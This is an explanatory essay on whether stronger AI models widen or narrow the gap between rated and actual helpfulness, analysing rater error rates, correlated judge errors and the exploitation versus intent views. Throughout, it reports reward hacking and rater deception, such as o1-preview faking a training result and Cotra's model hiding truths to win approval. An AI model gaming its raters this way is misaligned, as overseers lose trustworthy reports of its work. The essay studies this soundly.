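# How to tell whether the gap between rated and actual helpfulness grows or shrinks with AI capability

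## What the gap is and how it is measured across models

AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn much of their behaviour from ratings. A person or a program scores the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. Developers and buyers then use the same kind of score to decide which model is better. Ratings contain mistakes, so a model can seem more helpful than it is.

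This surplus could grow or shrink as models improve. On the exploitation view, it grows because stronger models find and use more of the rater's mistakes. On the intent view, it shrinks because stronger models are better at inferring what raters want and providing it, so they rely less on those mistakes. These predictions are hard to compare because "the surplus grows" can mean several things that do not always happen together.

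### Raters and why they err

A rater is anyone or anything that scores a model's output. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, AI labels and programmatic checks as sources of training scores. For example, a person can pick the better of two answers, a second AI model can grade an answer against a checklist, or a test suite can run a program and count the tests it passes. The model being scored is called the policy.

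The best-known way of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. First, people give feedback on a batch of the model's outputs. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict those judgements and can score new outputs without a person. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy, the model being trained, to increase the approval that the reward model predicts, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

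People approve of bad outputs for several reasons. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators have limited time and attention, and that paying them per item rewards cutting corners. Evaluators may also miss important information. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human judgements of flat images learned to place itself between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it. Even with no time limit, evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors. A wrong answer can also win approval because it sounds confident.

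Automated raters also make errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that unit tests can be incomplete, miss edge cases or fail to recognise a correct solution. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), AI judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers, which may demand an exact match, tend to reject right ones. The first error raises a model's score and the second lowers it.

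### Rated and actual helpfulness

Rated helpfulness is the score or approval a rater gives an output, and actual helpfulness is how well that output serves the user. The gap is rated minus actual helpfulness on the same outputs. One source of the gap is reward hacking, which is scoring well in a way the task's author did not intend. An honest mistake that the rater misses widens the gap just as much.

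Researchers can't measure actual helpfulness directly, so they estimate it with a reference that takes more effort to obtain than ordinary ratings. For code, the reference may be a second set of tests that the model never sees, as in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). It may also be a panel of experts with no time limit, which is roughly the "oracle" that *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from the ratings of hurried people and from the score used in training. Or it may be what happens later. *RLHS* (2025) compared a model trained on immediate human feedback with one trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. The first model produced more immediate satisfaction, but the second did better on the user's true utility and on ratings given in hindsight.

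Cost is the main reason developers don't train on better references when they exist. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) explains that the true verifier is often too expensive or technically infeasible to run during training, so developers use a cheaper, less accurate one instead.

The reference for actual helpfulness is itself only a better rater. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle. The same caution applies to the "gold evaluator" in some experiments, a stronger evaluator whose ratings the experimenters define as the truth.

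### The gap when outputs are either right or wrong

The arithmetic is simplest when each output is right or wrong and the rater either approves or rejects it. Three numbers then describe the situation:

- *a*, accuracy: the share of outputs that are right.
- *f*, the false approval rate: of the wrong outputs, the share that the rater approves.
- *n*, the wrongful rejection rate: of the right outputs, the share that the rater rejects.

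Approvals come from two places. The rater approves a share 1 − *n* of the right outputs, which contributes *a*(1 − *n*), and a share *f* of the wrong ones, which contributes (1 − *a*)*f*. So:

approval rate = *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting the true accuracy *a* leaves the gap:

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *an*

The first term counts undeserved approvals and the second counts undeserved rejections, so the gap can be negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation and shows that the two terms cancel when the model's accuracy is *f*/(*f* + *n*). With *f* at 30% and *n* at 10%, the rater overstates the accuracy of any model below 75% and understates the accuracy of any model above it.

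Real raters differ widely on these numbers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had several AI judges grade one model's answers to 1,000 medical prompts, criterion by criterion, and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5 gave undeserved credit in 4.4% of all judgements and withheld deserved credit in 3.0%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker judge, the figures were 37.1% and 1.0%. These are shares of all judgements, so they correspond to (1 − *a*)*f* and *an*, and subtracting the second from the first gives the gap. For the same answers, the gap was 1.4 points with GPT-5 and 36.1 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

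To compare models, hold the rater's wrongful rejection rate at 10% and consider three invented cases.

| Case | Accuracy (*a*) | False approval rate (*f*) | Approval rate | Gap | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 30% | 60% | 10 points | 25% |
| Strong model, same tasks | 80% | 50% | 82% | 2 points | 12% |
| Strong model, harder tasks | 50% | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 36% |

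Out of 100 tasks, the weak model gets 50 right. The rater approves 45 of the right outputs and 15 of the wrong ones, so it gives 60 approvals for 50 right answers. A quarter of those approvals, 15 of 60, are mistakes. This wrong share of approvals is the figure that matters to a user who acts on every output the rater approves.

The strong model's errors are more convincing, and the rater approves half of them, up from 30%. But the strong model makes only 20 errors on the same tasks. The rater approves 10 of those errors and 72 of the 80 right answers, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, and the share of approvals that go to wrong answers halves. If the false approval rate had stayed at 30%, the gap would have fallen to minus 2. The more convincing errors therefore added 4 points to the gap, and greater accuracy removed 12.

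The gap may be smaller for the strong model only because it makes fewer errors for the rater to miss. This is the competence-only account. The gap alone therefore can't show that the strong model is less inclined to exploit the rater.

The strong model can also be given harder tasks, so that it again succeeds half the time. If its false approval rate stays the same, the gap is 20 points, twice the weak model's, and more than a third of the approvals are wrong. Comparing models on tasks chosen so that each succeeds equally often is called matched difficulty here. It removes the advantage a strong model gets from making fewer mistakes. It is also arguably closer to how people use better models, since they tend to give them harder work.

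A claim that the gap is growing needs to specify the measure and the set of tasks. On the same tasks, the strong model has a higher false approval rate than the weak model, but a smaller gap and a smaller share of approvals that are wrong. On matched tasks, all three are larger for the strong model.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody and Huang, 2023) points out that precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, depends on how common actual positives are in the sample. Specificity, which is one minus the false approval rate, does not depend on this if the reference labels are perfect. The wrong share of approvals is one minus precision, so it changes with the model's accuracy even when the rater behaves identically. This is a reason to prefer the false approval rate for judging whether errors have become harder to catch.

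Still, a rater's false approval rate isn't fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a case in which an automated verifier working without a reference answer approved 32% of wrong outputs from a weak generator and 83% from a stronger one. The same verifier wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter. A change of model can therefore shift *f*, and a change of tasks can shift *n*, even if *a* stays the same.

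These shifts can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two AI judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. They overrated Qwen's accuracy and underrated Gemma's, so Gemma's gap was negative even though the judges were especially poor at catching its wrong answers. By the formula, this can only happen if they also rejected many of its right answers.

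Many raters give points instead of a verdict, so the gap depends on the units. Wahi defines the gap as expected proxy reward minus expected true reward, and warns that it is meaningless until both are on a common scale. A rater that scores every output five points above its true reward has a gap of five but still ranks the outputs perfectly. He recommends reporting both scores separately, along with the change in the gap since before optimisation, which removes the effect of any constant overscoring.

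### When the reference makes the same mistakes

In the earlier example of the strong model on harder tasks, the true gap was 20 points. If the reference also accepts a fifth of the wrong outputs, the model's measured accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The measured gap then falls to 10 points, even though neither the model nor the rater has changed.

The measured false approval rate depends on which errors the reference misses, because researchers compute it over the outputs that the reference marks wrong. If the reference misses wrong outputs at random, the ones it catches are a representative sample and the measured rate stays at 50%. If it misses only outputs that also fooled the rater, the measured rate drops to 37.5%, and the share of approved outputs that are wrong appears to be 21% instead of 36%. Foody and Huang describe the general pattern, in which a study can substantially underestimate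 the true error rate when two sets of errors are strongly correlated. It is natural to expect such a correlation here, because an argument that persuades a hurried reader may well persuade a patient one.

There is direct evidence of shared errors for AI references. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found a strong positive correlation between models' capability and the similarity of their errors, after adjusting for agreement due to accuracy alone. Using a different design of judge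 does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, even when each vendor's higher-tier product did the judging.

If errors converge as models improve, an AI reference will miss more of what strong models get wrong, and the measured gap will shrink even if the real gap does not. An AI reference can also make the gap seem to grow. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the answer key for the rest, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. If such a judge serves as the reference, strong models look worse than they are and the gap seems to grow with capability. The gap falls as capability rises if the judge is the rater instead, whatever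 the policy is doing.

Even strong references can differ on whether training helped a model. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their three-model panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth; its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. In their experiment, judges with the grading rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training.

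### Capability and optimisation pressure

Capability is what a model can do at its best. Optimisation pressure is how hard somebody has trained or selected a model to score well with a given rater. A new commercial model often has more of both than its predecessor, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

Optimization pressure can widen the gap even when capability doesn't change. Wahi distinguishes three ways to apply it: updating the model's weights, sampling several outputs and keeping the one that scores highest (best-of-*n* selection), and rewriting the standing instructions in the prompt. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt that used an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

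A gap that widens while one model trains is therefore evidence about the effect of pressure. Evidence about the effect of capability requires models of different ability that have faced the same rater under equal pressure. Equal pressure might mean the same number of training steps or the same distance moved from the starting behaviour, which researchers often express as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In best-of-*n* selection, this divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* whatever the model's size, or about 1.8 in natural-log units for 16 samples. This makes selection an unusually simple way to apply comparable pressure across models. It doesn't determine how much exploitation to expect, because, as Wahi shows, a tiny movement is enough if the exploitable behaviour already lies close to the starting point.

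Capability isn't directly observable either, and studies use stand-ins for it.

Comparisons by size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), are cleanest within a single model family. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak rater. Models from different families also differ in data and training method, and a recent small model can outperform an old large one. Even within a family, a larger model may learn more from each training step, so training every model for the same number of steps may not apply the same optimization pressure.

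Release date is the most confounded measure of capability. Newer models differ from older ones in size, data, the amount of training on ratings and the quality of the raters, and their developers have had time to patch exploits found in earlier models. A trend by date is therefore weak evidence about the effect of capability, though it is still useful to somebody deciding whether to trust the latest product.

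Benchmark scores come closer to measuring ability, but they are still ratings, and a model can score well because it was trained on similar questions. A benchmark may also test the wrong skill. Zhao and colleagues rank coding agents by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They call it a "coarse proxy", which seems fair, since MMLU scores are little direct evidence of whether a model can build a working database.

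Thinking time is the amount of computation a model uses before giving its final answer. Changing it does not change the model's weights, so any difference in the gap cannot come from extra training. But if the model can check its rating as it works, by running the visible tests and revising, more thinking time also lets it optimize more for that rating. In *SpecBench*, each extra search step gives the model another chance to repair the program, but also another chance to fit it to the visible tests.

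## The case that stronger models exploit more rater errors

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue other goals, because it lets them try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. For example, if you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages on him and keep whichever works, or build a predictive model of him and search for a message that will move him. Neither method will help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising someone's reported satisfaction and helping them live well. In each pair, the first goal is already easier to pursue.

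In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman quotes an older text of Christiano's about an AI that people train by scoring what they see on a screen. Christiano argued that a world can look good on screen without being good. He thought the gap between the two was already large and expected it to become much larger. He reasoned that what the sensors show is much less constrained than the state of the world, so a good picture is often easier to produce than a good outcome.

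Christiano writes about the direction of whole societies. The narrower claim, about one model and its rater, is that rated helpfulness rises faster than actual helpfulness as the model improves.

### Whether a rater can be safe to optimise against

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) shows that an imperfect rater is rarely harmless, even if it only ignores fine distinctions. The paper calls a proxy reward (here, the rater's score) unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. If the model can behave in any way, including at random, a score that isn't just a rescaled copy of the true reward is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward can't guide training.

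When a rater gives the qualities of an answer different weights from their true ones, there is in principle some change that raises the rating while making the answer worse. Suppose an answer's true value is its substance, but the rater gives one point for each unit of substance and half a point for each unit of polish. Replacing one unit of substance with three of polish then raises the rating by half a point and lowers the true value by one point.

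A particular model may be unable to make the trade, though. Skalse and colleagues also show that when the set of possible behaviours is finite, useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist. This suggests, although their theorem doesn't establish it, that a rater might be safe for a weak model, which has fewer possible behaviours, but unsafe for a stronger one.

The theorem establishes only that a harmful trade exists, which is a long way from showing that training will find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and asks for a threshold on true reward instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting test. Take a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward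 than the reference policy did:

true reward of the proxy-maximising policy < true reward of the reference policy

The gap can grow even when this test isn't met. If training raises a model's rated helpfulness from 60 to 90 and its actual helpfulness from 50 to 55, the gap grows from 10 points to 35, but the user is still slightly better off. The exploitation view predicts a growing gap but doesn't depend on the stronger claim that training makes models worse.

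### From a rater's error to a model's habit

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives the most detailed account of how a model might come to exploit its rater's errors. It follows an imagined model, Alex, that a company trains with human feedback on a wide range of difficult tasks.

The argument starts with raters' systematic errors, which reward the same behavior every time, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings. Cotra points out that people like quick fixes that cause problems later, spend too little on preventing rare disasters and are slow to notice small harms spread across many people. A model running a supply chain could therefore score well by visibly improving daily efficiency while making the chain less robust to rare shortages in ways its raters don't see.

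Training then reinforces whatever scored well, for good reasons or bad. Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty might be a simple or natural strategy, so training would settle on it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She thinks relying on this would be "dangerous and brittle", because the training process would have to be powerful enough to produce an extremely capable model but too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more.

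The simplest way greater capability adds to the problem is by making a model more likely to find exploits during training. Training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. Suppose a weak model produces an exploitative answer once in 100,000 attempts and a strong one once in 1,000. Over 1,000 training attempts, the weak model has about a 1% chance of ever producing the answer, and the strong model has about a 63% chance. Once the answer earns a high score, the model becomes more likely to produce it again. Both models train for equally long, so the difference comes from capability. These rates are invented, but one reason to expect a difference in this direction is that developers want models that find unexpected solutions, and exploits are often unexpected solutions.

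A stronger model can also predict its rater better. Cotra compares Alex to a college student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays. Ratings reveal a lot about what raters look for, what they understand and their biases. Developers can't easily hide this information, and mostly wouldn't want to, because a model that understands people is a better assistant. But when raters are wrong and the model knows it, it can predict that the truth will score badly. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would score higher by concealing a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than by announcing it.

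If the rater stays the same as the model gets stronger, its errors become easier to exploit. Developers do improve their raters, but Cotra argues that the usual improvements would not make honesty the best-scoring strategy. More thoughtful raters would catch more deception, and she expects most everyday misbehaviour to disappear, but the best-scoring strategy would shift towards exploiting the raters' remaining blind spots. Honesty could at best tie, and only if the training data contained no situation where the model could tell that deception would score higher.

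Some recent evidence supports each side. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, reports general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking. It also reports that AI agents often look for another route when developers block the first one.

### Exploitation without intent

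Cotra calls Alex's strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever doing so gets a higher score. This strategic exploitation requires a model to represent what the rater wants separately from the score the rater is likely to give, and to act on the score.

Much exploitation doesn't require a model to have a theory of its human judges. The simulated robot hand learned to block the camera's view of an object because some movements happened to earn approval and training made them more common. Rogero describes a newer case, from OpenAI's account of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained on those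 scores mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI then used some of their outputs to train further models, which strengthened the tendency.

The exploitation view is correct if either trained habits or strategic exploitation increases with capability, but the two should show up differently. A trained habit depends on what a particular rater rewarded, so a developer who notices it can penalise it. Strategic exploitation could appear with a rater the model has never encountered, as soon as the model works out how that rater scores answers. Cotra expects that punishing the attempts people catch would push the model towards ones they can't catch.

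The 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that reward hacking has begun to shift from accidental to deliberate. Older systems mostly found exploits through random exploration, whereas recent models often reason explicitly about how their work will be evaluated. This reasoning is evidence that a model has taken the scoring into account, but it doesn't always look like a plan to deceive. The post cites a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. Thaman interprets this to mean that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

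### Exploits that a weak model can't perform

To interfere with an automated test, a model may have to work out how the test computes its score, write code that changes the result and fix that code when it fails. A model that can't do these things won't produce such exploits, even if it is inclined to. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that many recent exploits would have been too difficult for models from before 2024, even if they had been inclined to try them.

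The chance that a model exploits its rater is the chance that it can, multiplied by the chance that it does so if it can. A small model may be almost certain to lack the ability, and then its good behaviour is almost no evidence of what it would do if it had the ability. People who expect stronger models to exploit rater errors more are therefore not much reassured by safe behaviour in small models. If exploitation requires a threshold level of capability, its rate could stay flat for several generations of models and then jump.

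Cotra also expects the problem of models playing the training game to get worse with scale, even though other safety problems have eased as models improved. Larger models are usually better at recognising what their training was meant to teach and applying it to new situations, so they are less likely to produce prejudiced speech, for example. Playing the training game is also a case of generalising well, because the model has learned to earn reward, so the same ability would make that behaviour more likely.

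The threshold argument can explain away any reassuring result. If a small model exploits nothing, it may have been too weak, and the same could be said of the next model up. A fairer test would offer the small model an exploit it can perform and see whether it does. The argument also gives little indication of what happens after the jump, and *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* leaves open whether still more capability makes exploitation more or less frequent. Rogero finds that more capable models exploit graders in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they do it more often is mixed. The first finding is weak support for a growing gap, since more capable models do nearly everything in more sophisticated ways.

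### Why not just do the task?

One objection is that a model able to fool its rater should also be able to do the task. If so, exploiting rater errors might be temporary, or might never be worth the effort.

A toy example shows where the objection succeeds. Suppose each task has a numbered difficulty, and a model solves every task up to its own skill level. A model needs a skill of 6 to fool the rater, whatever the task. The rater approves all right answers, and a model that can fool the rater does so whenever it can't solve the task.

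| Model's skill | Difficulty of the ten tasks | Solved | Wrong but approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 points |
| 6 | 1 to 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 points |
| 8 | 1 to 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 points |
| 8 | 5 to 14 | 4 | 6 | 60 points |
| 10 | 7 to 16 | 4 | 6 | 60 points |

On the original ten tasks, the gap appears at skill 6 and then shrinks, and a model with a skill of 10 would have no gap. The objection therefore holds for a fixed set of tasks that models eventually master. But when difficulty is matched so that each model can solve four tasks in ten, the gap jumps from zero to 60 points as skill rises and stays there.

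The reply to the objection is that some tasks remain harder than fooling the rater, and models gain from exploiting rater errors on those tasks. Christiano's pairs are meant to illustrate this. For example, persuading Bob may be much easier than helping him judge what sort of society he wants. Some evidence also suggests that models turn to exploits when a task is too hard. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a test by METR, which evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program for training a model. After several failed attempts, it faked the training result. The post reports that many observed cases followed similar failures, though it's unclear how typical this is. Rogero likewise reports that models that behave well on standard tasks may start exploiting the grader on harder versions.

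In the toy example, the gap doesn't keep growing at matched difficulty. For it to keep growing, the rater's errors would have to vary in how hard they are to exploit, so that each improvement lets the model exploit more of them. This is plausible, but it is an additional claim.

Being able to do the task also doesn't help when the rater marks the right answer wrong, as in Cotra's example of the medieval Church. A weak model shares the rater's false belief and wins approval by repeating it. A strong model knows the belief is false but repeats it anyway and wins the same approval. The gap on that question is the same for both models, even though the strong model knows enough to close it.

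### The assumption that carries the argument

The view that stronger models exploit more rater errors depends most on the assumption that raters don't keep up with models, so that fooling the rater remains easier than doing the tasks people actually delegate. If the rater makes no errors that the model can exploit, a model optimizing only for its score will produce the same outputs as one optimizing for actual helpfulness. But training can select outputs that exploit such errors when they are common, even if the model has no strategy for doing so.

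Cotra largely assumes the lag to see what follows from it. In her scenario, the company takes only basic precautions, and she sets aside more advanced methods in which AI helps people supervise AI. If those methods reliably kept up with the models, she writes, there would still be risks, but different ones. When she wrote, she saw no strong evidence that they could.

In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a future in which very few humans understand the most important domains, and people can hardly spot subtle errors in work they don't understand. But he is more hopeful about raters than his essay might suggest. Replying to Shulman, he says that most plausible ways of corrupting what people see would involve intermediate stages with hints of the corruption. A weaker AI could recognise those hints, and the model would get a low reward for them. He expects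 this defence to break down eventually, but "quite late", and his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

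## The case that stronger models better infer what raters intend

The same understanding of people that could help a model fool its raters could also help it work out what they meant to reward. Someone who asks for a short summary for their boss also wants it to be accurate and free of office gossip, but is unlikely to say so. A strong model will usually pick up on these wishes, which a weak one may miss. On the intent view, this is the main change as models improve.

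### What larger models learn from a little guidance

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It compared language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using a prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant. The prompt made the models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses, and larger models benefited more. It also made small models worse at tasks such as coding, but hardly affected large ones. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models with the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. Presumably they already had a concept of this sort of assistant from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and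 the prompt only had to bring it out.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in models trained on human preferences. This training lowered small models' scores on many language tests but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It also improved large models' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and the improvement grew with model size. It is not obvious why large models would get better at these questions if the training had only taught them to please crowdworkers.

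Still, this evidence about the gap is indirect. The TruthfulQA test was multiple choice, so it measured which answer a model favours, not what it would write to win approval. The models' rated helpfulness could also have risen faster than their accuracy.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked an AI model to compare pairs of responses according to one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and trained a reward model on its choices. This reward model detected conventional harms better than one trained on human feedback, and it gave lower scores to responses that expressed a desire for power or self-preservation. Only large models recognised some of the subtler traits, such as a wish to keep one's options open, and this ability appeared quite abruptly as size increased. Crowdworkers judged an assistant trained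 against the reward model based on the broad principle to be almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with more specific principles.

The tests for power-seeking only covered what models say they want, which may differ from what they do. A broad principle also leaves the model to supply most of the meaning. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the model takes this meaning from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release. A large model can therefore have a rich concept of "good for humanity" that differs slightly from what its developers intended.

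More recent statements of the intent view are bolder. The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that "intent-alignment is basically happening", though he isn't fully convinced. He describes current models as really nice and somewhat naive, which isn't what he would expect if optimising for imperfect scores had given them alien values. According to *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they couldn't do ten years ago.

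The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and suggests that doubters try a really capable one. This is weak evidence about the gap, because a reader impressed by a model's moral reasoning is another rater, with the same blind spots raters usually have.

### How ratings could teach the intended goal

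Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) gives a more general argument for optimism. They argue that human values can't be very complex, since nearly everyone in a society understands them and children learn them within a few years. A model that has read a large share of what people have written should therefore have learned them too.

*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, also by Pope, explains why it matters that the model learns these concepts before anyone rates it. Evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, but our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them want it directly. It gave them sexual desire instead, which stopped tracking fitness so closely once people had contraception. Training exposes an AI model to human values directly, so the model already has a concept of them that ratings can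 reinforce. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) similarly says that in current training, models absorb values from human text, and feedback on their outputs refines those values.

On this account, ratings mostly select among concepts the model already has. Suppose a rater prefers answers that cite a source, admit uncertainty and skip the preamble. A model with no concept of reliable help has to learn these as three separate habits, while a stronger model can infer that the rater wants an answer they can act on. That inference explains all three preferences and also guides the model in situations nobody has rated.

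*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn et al., 2024) provides some support for this step. Wynn et al. trained AI agents to choose between actions that people had judged on qualities such as honesty and fairness. Agents generalised better from these judgements when they represented the similarities between actions more as people do. This helps the intent view only if stronger models also organise concepts in a more human way, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

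Many rules would fit any batch of ratings, so the argument also needs a reason for the model to learn the right one. "Give users what they want" and "give users what they want, unless this rater will mistake something else for it" produce the same answer whenever the rater judges correctly. The second rule is the first plus a description of the rater's mistakes. If training favours simple rules, the model should tend to learn the first.

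Belrose and Pope make a related argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. If a model were secretly plotting against its developers, they argue, gradient descent would convert the circuitry it used for plotting into circuitry that improves performance directly. By the same reasoning, a model would keep circuitry for tracking a rater's quirks only if that circuitry raised its score, which it does when the rater keeps making the same mistake.

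### Random errors and shared biases

Suppose five raters each pick the worse of two answers 20% of the time because they are tired or click the wrong button. If their errors are independent, the majority picks the worse answer only about 6% of the time. Now suppose the worse answer sounds more confident, so each rater has a 60% chance of preferring it. The majority then picks it about 68% of the time, and adding raters pushes that figure towards 100%.

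The same difference determines whether simplicity favours the intended rule. Suppose a learner has two explanations for 1,000 comparisons by one rater. One is that the rater prefers the better answer. The other is that the rater prefers the better answer unless the worse one sounds more confident. The explanations agree on the 950 comparisons where the better answer sounds at least as confident, and disagree on the other 50. If the rater follows the rule 80% of the time under either explanation, each of those 50 choices is four times as likely under one explanation as under the other.

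If the rater's errors are random, the rater picks the better answer in about 40 of the 50 comparisons. The 10 errors cancel 10 of these correct choices, and the remaining 30 favour the intended rule by 4³⁰ to one. A preference for simpler rules would increase these odds further.

If the rater is biased towards confident prose and picks the confident answer 40 times, the odds are 4³⁰ (or 2⁶⁰) to one in favour of the bias. A standard penalty for complexity halves an explanation's prior odds for each extra bit needed to describe it, so the intended rule is more probable only if the bias takes more than 60 extra bits to describe. With 10,000 comparisons of the same kind, the bias would have to take more than 600, because evidence for it accumulates while the penalty stays the same.

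Training a neural network isn't exactly a calculation of this kind, but the example shows why Cotra was wary of relying on simplicity to favour honesty. It also exposes a problem with the intent view's starting point, because pretraining gives a strong model the concept of confident prose as well as the concept of help, so the bias may take very few bits to describe. A pretrained model may also already distinguish obvious lies from subtle ones, so raters who penalise the lies they catch could teach it to prefer subtle ones.

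Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to score well with one reward model and checked its outputs with the other. This kind of test can detect random errors but can easily miss biases that both halves share. The two reward models agreed quite well until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust, which suggests that greater capability can also improve automated raters.

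This test detects when a policy exploits errors found in only one half of the data. If crowdworkers in both halves liked confident prose, both reward models would learn to reward it, and the policy could exploit the bias without the scores diverging. Kundu and colleagues' method has a similar limitation. They wrote four principles for each trait they wanted to discourage and picked one at random for each comparison, because earlier work had found that mixing principles made reward models more robust. Mixing can average out the quirks of a particular wording, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that affects how the AI rater reads all four.

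### Why a good model of a rater includes the rater's mistakes

The most fundamental objection to the intent view is that knowing everything about how people behave may not reveal what they want. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI can predict the person perfectly from the table, but it still has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks nobody has made much progress on this in general.

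A perfect prediction of the person includes their mistakes, so an AI that acts on it will do exactly as well as the person. To do better, it needs to know which choices were mistakes, and the table doesn't label them. Methods for inferring goals from behaviour usually assume a simple pattern of error, such as that people tend to choose better actions but sometimes slip at random. Christiano objects that humans are not rational agents "with some noise on top". Training the AI to predict more accurately won't help either, because accuracy measures how well a model captures all of someone's behaviour, not how well it separates good decisions from bad ones.

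The same problem arises with ratings. A rater's approval of a confident wrong answer looks just like their approval of a right one, and a stronger model will predict both more accurately. It may therefore understand the rater better in the way that proponents of the exploitation view expect.

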